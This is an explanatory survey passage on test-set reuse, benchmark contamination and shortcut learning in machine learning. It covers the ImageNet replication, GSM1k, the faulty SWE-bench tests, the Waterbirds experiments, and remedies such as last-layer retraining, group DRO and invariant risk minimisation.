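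Choosing models by their scores on the same test set for years could lead to overfitting, even if nobody cheats and no model trains on that set. Suppose 1,000 models would each get 80% of pictures right in the long run, and someone scores them all on the same 10,000 pictures. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest model will score about 81.3%. Whoever publishes that score will report an improvement that wouldn't appear on new pictures.

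### ImageNet again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates and asked which belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. The researchers then chose 10,000 pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same source as the original. Two of the researchers labelled these pictures, a task paid students had done for the original dataset.

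Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain the ImageNet drop. But the order of the models hardly changed:

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
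| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old pictures therefore came with slightly more than a point on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.69 points. The newer models kept their lead on the new pictures, but would have lost most of it if a decade of progress had consisted of tuning to the test pictures.

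Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect count a new model as progress only if it clearly beats the old record. The models may also be so alike that thousands of attempts amount to far fewer independent ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score on the new test set by about the same number of points.

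Another limit of a rebuilt test set matters more for shortcuts. Because the researchers copied the procedure, they would also have copied any artifact it creates. If the photographer whose camera stamps the date on cow pictures takes a thousand new ones, the new pictures will have the stamp too. The ImageNet experiment is therefore good evidence against overfitting to particular pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether the models recognise animals by texture or background.

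### Why the scores fell

The drop seems to have come mainly from the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues made two further ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that a larger share of workers had picked. In the main experiment, where that share averaged 0.73, average accuracy was 11.8 points below accuracy on the original test set. At 0.85 it was 3.2 points below, and at 0.93 it was 2.1 points above. All three sets contained correctly labelled Flickr pictures, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the lowest and highest, roughly the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

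But the main test set was supposed to match the original in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching, which they compare to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads every time. The two groups now have identical records, but over the next ten flips the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

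Selection frequency is also noisy when only about ten workers judge each picture, because a mediocre picture sometimes gets eight votes out of ten by luck. The Flickr pool probably contained many mediocre pictures, while the ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of selection, so a high count was more often luck for a new picture than for an old one. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5.

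So most of the drop came from how people gathered the data. This strengthens the case against overfitting, because less of the drop is left to explain. It also weakens Recht and colleagues' more pessimistic reading that classifiers can't cope with even slightly different pictures. Still, if a careful attempt to copy a test set can shift scores by eight points, PNASNet's 82.9% reflects ImageNet's selection of pictures as much as the model itself.

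### The line between old and new accuracy

The fitted line seems to show that better models are also more robust, since they lose fewer points. Part of this is an effect of percentages, which bunch up near 100. A model at 98% can't gain as many points as a model at 50%, so researchers often use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the matching position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

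probit(new accuracy) = u × probit(original accuracy) + v

where u and v are the same for all the models.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every model a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, u depends on how widely they vary in each test set and v on how much harder the new pictures are on average. When only the average difficulty changes, u is 1 and every model moves down by the same distance.

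The real models come close to this. On the probit scale, the ImageNet drop is 0.36 for PNASNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for Fisher vectors. For the main CIFAR-10 models it is between 0.42 and 0.47, with no clear trend. So the better models weren't really more robust, but the extra years of tuning hadn't hurt them much either. The slightly larger drop for the better ImageNet models could reflect a little overfitting.

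In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this regularity extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 if the original accuracy predicts the new accuracy perfectly. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet, and still 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years, where each model was scored on the region of the world where it was least accurate. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures, fell on the same lines as deep networks.

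More training pictures from the original source moved a model along the line but not above it. As with the million cow photographs, the extra pictures improved the model without making it less dependent on the source.

Miller and colleagues also tested models that had trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. Nothing in that training favoured the original CIFAR-10 pictures over a rebuilt set, and the models' scores fell less than usual on the rebuilt set, but they still fell. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning what is peculiar to CIFAR-10, and part from the new pictures being harder for current models.

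The linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data doesn't always hold. Models that classified patches of breast tissue with 95% accuracy on slides from their training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding a simple kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44.

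In Miller and colleagues' simple theory, the linear relation between models' accuracy on the original and new test sets holds when the direction of the shift is unrelated to the differences between the models. New Flickr pictures probably come close to meeting this condition. Slides from a new hospital that stains them differently may not, if some models depend on the colour of the stain and others don't.

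### Hardt's defence: trust the ranking

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. He accepts nearly all the usual complaints about them, including data artifacts. He also points out that machine learning made enormous progress even though its researchers put their test sets on the internet, while statisticians wanted test sets kept secret. He explains this by arguing that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't.

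ImageNot is a dataset of noisy pictures from the web that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence about methods for making models. Someone who chose ResNet over AlexNet because of ImageNet would have made the right choice for ImageNot too. But the researchers retrained every network, so the result isn't evidence about models that are already trained. A hospital that buys a trained network gets whatever that network learned from its training images, including any shortcuts.

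Hardt thinks the defence is weaker for language models. Only the developer knows what a model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because it had more training relevant to the test. He suggests training every model further on the same task-specific examples before scoring it.

Ranking models by their average rank across tasks creates another problem, because adding new models can reverse the order of two existing models whose scores haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They take the last two places on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average rank becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

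### School arithmetic and leaked questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for its effects by rebuilding GSM8k, then a standard set of primary-school word problems. People wrote the 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models, and the researchers kept the set private.

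They also did more than compare averages to check that the old and new problems matched. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. If a later model did much worse on the new set, harder questions would therefore be an unlikely explanation.

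Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8%. These included nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the models made by Mistral, a French company. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no difference. Even the models that dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half the new problems.

Leaked questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k's test questions tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training problems resembling GSM8k's, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. That would be the kind of overfitting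 to the test set that the ImageNet experiment did not find.

These results are now dated. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k in 2024, and the researchers expected GSM1k to become too easy as well. Evidence from programming is more relevant to recent models.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix counts only if it passes every test in a set that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the flawed ones.

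OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems. They judged that 82 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 49 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In 26 problems, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. The other seven problems had assorted faults.

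The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not reliably solve them in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct code makes a problem look hard, so such tests are more common among the problems that models fail, just as wrong answer keys were more common among the picture questions that survived filtering. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share could be higher, since the review didn't cover the other 362, but those are less likely to have this fault because o3's fixes regularly passed their tests. Some of their tests could still be so lenient that they accept wrong code, which a review of failures wouldn't find.

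Even a fault rate of 16.4% matters at the top of the leaderboard. If the 82 faulty problems could be solved only by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score 83.6%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

A model may solve a problem because it has already seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification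 number.

A problem with a faulty test thus measures memory rather than programming skill. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, and has stopped reporting scores. This is convincing for the last few points. But OpenAI didn't measure how many points the leaked solutions added, and a model that scores 40% is almost certainly worse at programming than one that scores 80%. The ranking can survive here too, as long as the models' scores are far enough apart.

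OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of leakage. OpenAI later found faults that broke about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public problems, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. The 30% is a share of all the public problems, so the result is worse than a direct comparison with the 59.4% suggests.

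### Equal scores, different models

A ranking doesn't help in choosing between models with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models trained identically except for the random seed, the number that determines such things as a network's starting weights. The models had almost the same held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

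"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. Nothing in such a procedure favors the model that works for the right reasons, even if that model is among the candidates.

The earlier toy examples show how this differs from an ordinary shortcut. With the cows and camels, the background rule scored higher than the shape rule, so training favored it, and a second run would probably produce the same result. With the stars and moons, position and shape scored equally well, so which rule the model learned depended on everything else about the training, which may include the seed.

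A developer can train the same model several times with different seeds and compare the trained models on a stress test. If they all fail equally, the training data probably favour the wrong rule. If only some fail, the data don't determine which rule the model learns, and the developer may be able to get the better behaviour without losing held-out accuracy.

However, averaging over seeds doesn't always remove the differences. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues still saw accuracy vary widely at the new hospital after averaging each model over ten training runs.

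### Best on average and worst for most patients

Many researchers took the linear trends found by Miller and colleagues as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. If a shortcut raised accuracy on the original data distribution and lowered it on others, the models that did best on the original should often do badly on the others, and on average they don't. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this inference in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that the averages mix different kinds of examples, and that the trend can break down or reverse within some of those kinds.

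Marzyeh Ghassemi's group trained thousands of models on data from one setting and scored them in another. They then used a search procedure called OODSelect to look for parts of the new data on which the models that did best in the original setting tended to be wrong. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Ghassemi said that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. With chest X-rays, for example, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

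It may seem impossible for the best model to be the worst for three quarters of the patients. The following table, with invented numbers, shows how it can happen. Three models meet 1,000 patients at a new hospital:

| Model (invented numbers) | Accuracy at home | Group 1: 750 patients | Group 2: 250 patients | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 76% | 96% | 81.0% |
| B | 85% | 78% | 84% | 79.5% |
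| C | 80% | 80% | 72% | 78.0% |

The models rank in the same order overall as on the original benchmark, and a plot of original accuracy against new accuracy gives a perfectly straight line. But in the larger group the order is reversed. Model A still leads overall because it beats Model C by 24 points in the smaller group and trails it by only 4 in the larger one.

If w is the share of patients for whom A is worse than C, A's overall lead is

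(1 − w) × (A's lead in the other group) − w × (A's deficit in this group)

When w is 75%, A can be the best on average only if its lead in the small group is more than three times its deficit in the large one. When w is 6%, the deficit can be almost sixteen times the lead. For example, a model that is one point better for 94% of patients and fifteen points worse for the rest still has the higher average. A w of 6% therefore allows much greater harm to each affected patient, although 75% is the more alarming figure.

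A search like this will always find a reversal, even if all the models are equally good in every group, because the top models will fail on some patients by chance and the search collects those patients. The finding is more convincing when the selected patients share something a doctor would recognise, such as a pleural condition, or when the reversal also appears in models that weren't used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their subsets as semantically coherent. They also set aside the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking difficult cases for shortcuts.

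Their result doesn't contradict the ImageNet experiments, which concerned averages. Someone choosing an architecture for general use can still reasonably rely on the overall ranking. But a clinic that sees only patients from group 1 should choose model C, even though model A ranks first on a benchmark that reports a single number for each model.

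## Birds on the wrong background: the right feature is learned but not used

To find out why a network with a good average score fails a particular group, it helps to have data in which researchers planted the misleading cue themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind called Waterbirds. They combined photographs of birds with separate photographs of landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 pictures:

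| | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the examples in each row, as it did for the cows and camels. But here the bird always determines the label, so a rule that uses only the bird could in principle always be right.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these pictures in the ordinary way. It classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst of the four groups, was only 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

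A network that used only the background would average 95% and get every mismatched bird wrong. This one did better, so it must have used the bird somewhat. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was even wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test recognition of blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network averaged 94.8% but got only 41.1% of its worst group right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

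### Refitting only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest might have no features that describe the bird. Or it might have them and give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and then showing them birds on a plain grey background:

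| Training pictures | Worst group, birds in landscapes | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird could recognise birds almost as well as the others once the landscape was removed. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the link between bird and landscape from these pictures, yet it also lost 20 points when landscapes appeared. A worst-group score around 75% therefore doesn't prove on its own that a network relies on a shortcut. The score of 38.4% is much harder to explain without a shortcut, because the network with that score had trained on landscapes throughout.

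The last layer of such a network is simple. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed to repair only those weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
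3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, with a label for the background as well as the bird. Keep all of the smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each of the other three.
4. Run these pictures through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit with ten different random samples and average the weights.

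In the balanced sample the background is unrelated to the type of bird, so giving it weight does not improve the regression's predictions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while the average fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The drop in average accuracy is expected, because the average is calculated as if the background still matched the bird 95% of the time, and at that rate using the background improves predictions.

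### What the refit shows about the features

The frozen layers must have contained enough information about the bird for a weighted sum to pick it out, but that information may not have come from training on Waterbirds. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so the network probably had good bird features already. A comparison method in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper supports this. It discards training pictures until all four groups are as small as the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224. Training on those gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, and 224 pictures are probably too few to teach a network to recognize birds from scratch.

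Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a test without pre-training, using images made of two halves, one above the other. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and served as the shortcut. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9 in one version, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck in the third. When the top half always matched the label in training, the network relied entirely on the top half and got 0% right on images where it did not match the label. Harshay Shah and colleagues had reported the same behaviour in 2020 and called it extreme simplicity bias, meaning that a network relies on the simplest predictive feature and ignores others that predict as well or better.

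A logistic regression on the frozen features could still recover the 7 or 9, and the coat or dress, with high accuracy, so the network had not entirely ignored them. It could tell cars from trucks with high accuracy only if the training data contained some mismatched images, though 1% was enough. So a network can fail to learn the right feature if that feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the two always occur together in training.

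The weights of the last layer are sometimes only part of the problem. Refitting them on repainted ImageNet photographs raised the share of answers based on shape from 21% to 34%, whereas a network trained on such photographs from the start reached 81%.

Unlike the original training, the method also requires someone to suspect that the network relies on the background, label the background in a set of pictures, and have enough birds on mismatched backgrounds to fit a new layer. In the standard benchmarks, such birds make up a much larger share of the validation data than of the training data. Fitting the layer on the original training pictures worked less well, perhaps because the network had already memorised the mismatched birds in them, so their features no longer resembled those of new mismatched birds.

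### Why training starts with the shortcut

Training can give a lot of weight to a background that is wrong 5% of the time, even when the model has also learned bird features that are always right. A model with just two features shows how.

Let y be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The true feature is x₁ = y. The shortcut is x₂ = 5y in 95% of the examples and −5y in the rest. Its larger scale stands for the fact that a landscape fills most of the picture and is easy to detect. The model computes

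f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "waterbird" when f is positive. The loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), as in ordinary logistic regression. Both weights start at zero, and each step of training moves them in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. At zero, the push on a weight is half the average of y times its feature:

- for w₁, ½ × 1 = 0.5
- for w₂, ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.225. A feature contributes its weight times its size to the output, so the true feature contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the shortcut contributes 0.225 × 5 = 1.125, which is 22.5 times as much. The shortcut's larger size counts twice, because it makes the weight grow faster and then multiplies the weight. This alone would give a factor of 25, which the shortcut's unreliability reduces by only a tenth.

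After one step, the model classifies every image by its background, so it is right on the 95% where the background matches the bird and wrong on the rest. After ten steps, the shortcut contributes about 2.5 and the true feature about 0.18.

At this point the shortcut's contribution nearly stops growing. The model is already confident about the matching examples, so their gradients are small, while the few exceptions have a large loss and produce gradients that oppose the shortcut. Only the true feature lowers the loss on both groups, so its contribution keeps growing slowly. At roughly step 240 it overtakes the shortcut's, and the model classifies the exceptions correctly. If training continues, the shortcut's contribution settles near 1.5 while the true feature's grows without limit, so in this example training to convergence recovers the intended rule.

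Training on Waterbirds follows a similar order. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, the network got only 7.1% of its worst group right in the training data and 6.7% in the test data. When they trained it until it fitted every training example, those figures were 100% and 60.0%.

The shortcut wins in this example only because of its larger scale, so the example could seem to assume what it sets out to explain. If both features had scale 1, the true feature would lead from the start, with a first push of 0.5 against 0.45 for the shortcut. An analyst with two measured inputs would rescale them, but nobody sets the scale of the features in a deep network, and a cue that the network can detect easily behaves much like a feature with a large scale.

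### When memorising is cheaper

The 100% and the 60.0% also show a limit of the example. In the example, a model could classify the exceptions correctly only by using the true feature. A large network can instead memorize them from accidental details of each picture, and after that they no longer train it to rely on the bird.

Aahlad Puli and colleagues explain in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) why training can favour this solution even if the true feature is always right. Their argument concerns the margin, y × f, which measures how far the model's output favours the right answer. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss moves it towards weights that make the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. Equivalently, training favours the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at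 least 1. We can measure the size of the weights by the sum of their squares.

With the true feature alone, w₁ has to be 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut has scale 5, so a weight of 0.2 gives all the matching examples a margin of 1 and adds 0.04 to the sum. The exceptions then have a margin of −1. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are exceptions, and each picture has an accidental pattern of scale 20 that no other picture shares. To raise an exception's margin from −1 to 1, its pattern has to contribute 2, which takes a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the sum. All 50 exceptions add 0.5, for a total of 0.54. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions therefore takes little more than half the sum of squared weights that the true feature needs.

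The solution with the smallest weight norm is a mixture in which the true feature contributes 0.34 to the margin, the shortcut 0.59, and the accidental patterns the rest. It gets all 1,000 training examples right. But a new exception has an accidental pattern the model has never seen, which adds nothing to the margin. That leaves 0.34 − 0.59 = −0.25, so the model gets the example wrong.

With 10,000 examples, there is ten times as much to memorise. The true feature then contributes 0.83 and the shortcut 0.16, and the model classifies new exceptions correctly. More data from the same source can help when the intended rule is perfect and the model uses the shortcut only because its exceptions are few enough to memorise. It would not have helped with the cows and camels, where the shape rule made more mistakes than the background rule.

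Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that favour equal margins over large ones. A shortcut raises the margin on examples that fit it and lowers the margin on exceptions, so a model with equal margins can't use it. This works only if the intended feature determines the label. When a camel is behind a fence and its shape is hard to see, the background carries information that the shape doesn't, and a model that doesn't use the background will lose accuracy on ordinary pictures.

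Making it harder for the network to memorise training examples is not enough by itself. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times stronger than usual. With ordinary training, the network then classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly in the training data and 21.3% in the test data. It could no longer memorise the waterbirds on land, and because there were so few of them, it did better on average by getting most of them wrong.

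### A proof for a feature that is harder to find

In the two-feature model, the shortcut had the larger scale. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a related result for inputs that all have the same size, where the shortcut's only advantage is that it's simpler.

Each example in their setting is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two signs differ and negative if they agree (exclusive or, XOR). Neither sign alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to learn the combination. The third sign is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The other signs are random noise.

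They train a network with two layers, starting from small random weights, and follow how strongly each of its units responds to the shortcut and to the XOR signal. Training goes through three phases:

1. Very briefly, the units sort themselves out so that each one's response to the shortcut pushes the output in the helpful direction.
2. The response to the shortcut then grows exponentially. The response to the signal can grow by a similar factor per step, but it gets a much smaller head start, lower by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third sign.
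3. The network is now confident about nearly all the examples, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. The shortcut grows more slowly, and growth of the signal is close to zero.

By the theorem, after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy is close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on the exceptions. Both figures approach these limits as d grows. Every step uses fresh examples, so memorising plays no part in this result, unlike in the argument about margins.

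The proof's main assumption is that the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d, but in Waterbirds it is fixed at 5%. The proof also requires small starting weights and very large batches at each step, and it covers only this length of training. It therefore doesn't show that a real network will never learn the harder feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give some evidence that it will if exceptions are common enough. In simulations with 100 signs and a larger share of exceptions, the response to the shortcut rose and then fell, and several units picked up the signal around step 500. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the signal eventually grows at a rate of

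2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning the signal takes about three times as long in the second case. In small simulations, the network still kept the shortcut in a separate set of units after it had learned the signal. So far the proof does not cover this finding, but it fits well with last-layer retraining, which would then work by giving more weight to the units that carry the signal.

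### Training for the worst group

If the problem is that ordinary training minimises the average loss, an obvious remedy is to minimise something else. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

minimise, over all models, the largest of the average losses in groups 1, 2, 3 and 4

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases it when the group's loss is high, and uses it to scale that group's influence on the next training step. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the pictures the trained model classifies later.

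Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO made surprisingly little difference when they trained networks in the usual way until the networks fitted the whole training set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. A network that has memorised the training set has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. When they combined group DRO with the strong penalty on weights, which had made ordinary training worse, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

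Accuracy still fell most between training and test in the smallest group. The remedy was to add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Drawing equally often from every group during training is simpler and did nearly as well on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, where the groups depend on whether the hypothesis contains a negation such as "never", it scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues think it emphasized the rarest group so much that accuracy on other groups fell.

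All of these methods rely on a person's guess about which groups matter. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with at least two groups contains one whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO gains nothing, or at least one solution that group DRO would accept is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training. This shows that harm is possible, but not that it is typical. For example, a hospital that uses group DRO to protect patients by age and sex might leave patients with a rare complication worse off than ordinary training would.

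### Learning what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires less specific knowledge. Nobody has to identify the misleading cue, as long as the training data come from several known environments, such as different hospitals or years, in which the cue's correlation with the label differs.

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two countries, with equal numbers of each animal. In one country the background matches the animal 95% of the time, so an animal on grass is 19 times as likely to be a cow as a camel. In the other it matches 80% of the time, so a cow is only 4 times as likely. No single weight on the background is right for both countries. If the shape rule is right 90% of the time in each, the odds are 9 to 1 in both, so the same weight on shape works in both. IRM is designed to learn features for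 which the same last layer is the best one in every environment, which here means keeping shape and dropping the background.

The idea depends heavily on how the environments differ. If the background matches 95% of the time in both countries, it looks as invariant as the shape does. The chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs are a realistic case, since doctors insert them everywhere. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues objected in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that even in a simple linear setting, the method may need more environments than there are independent misleading features. A hospital with scans from three scanners has only three environments, but may have dozens of such features. The paper also showed that with non-linear models, IRM can fail badly on data unlike the training data, which is the situation it was meant for.

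IRM's results in practice are also discouraging. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it without group labels on GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute heart disease. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. This is only one dataset, and it left IRM little room to improve, because ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was already within 1.8 points of its 95.1% average. Still, several independent benchmark studies have found that well-tuned ordinary training matches or beats specialised methods for coping with new environments.

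### Letting the errors mark the groups

Just Train Twice doesn't use group labels or environments in its training data. It trains a first network, assumes that the examples this network gets wrong are the exceptions, and then trains a second network with extra weight on them. This relies on the first network learning the shortcut before it learns the exceptions. It also matters when the first network stops training, because it makes errors of all kinds if it stops too soon and none once it has memorised the training data. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the first phases of training they describe give a minimum for how long to train the first network.

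A related method, Automatic Feature Reweighting, refits the last layer on held-out examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss. Both methods are vulnerable to label errors, because a mislabelled picture also looks like an exception. In a dataset with 5% exceptions and 5% wrong labels, about half of the extra weight could go to mislabelled pictures.

"Without group labels" also needs a qualification. These methods have settings to choose, such as when to stop the first network, and researchers usually choose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, for which they need the groups after all. The following results, which Kirichenko and colleagues collected, show what each method had to know and its worst-group accuracy:

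| Method | Groups known in training data | Groups known in validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | no | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Training on a balanced subset | yes | for tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | yes | for tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | no | for fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

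Last-layer retraining performs nearly as well as group DRO with far fewer labels. Some of its advantage may come from fitting weights to the validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning.

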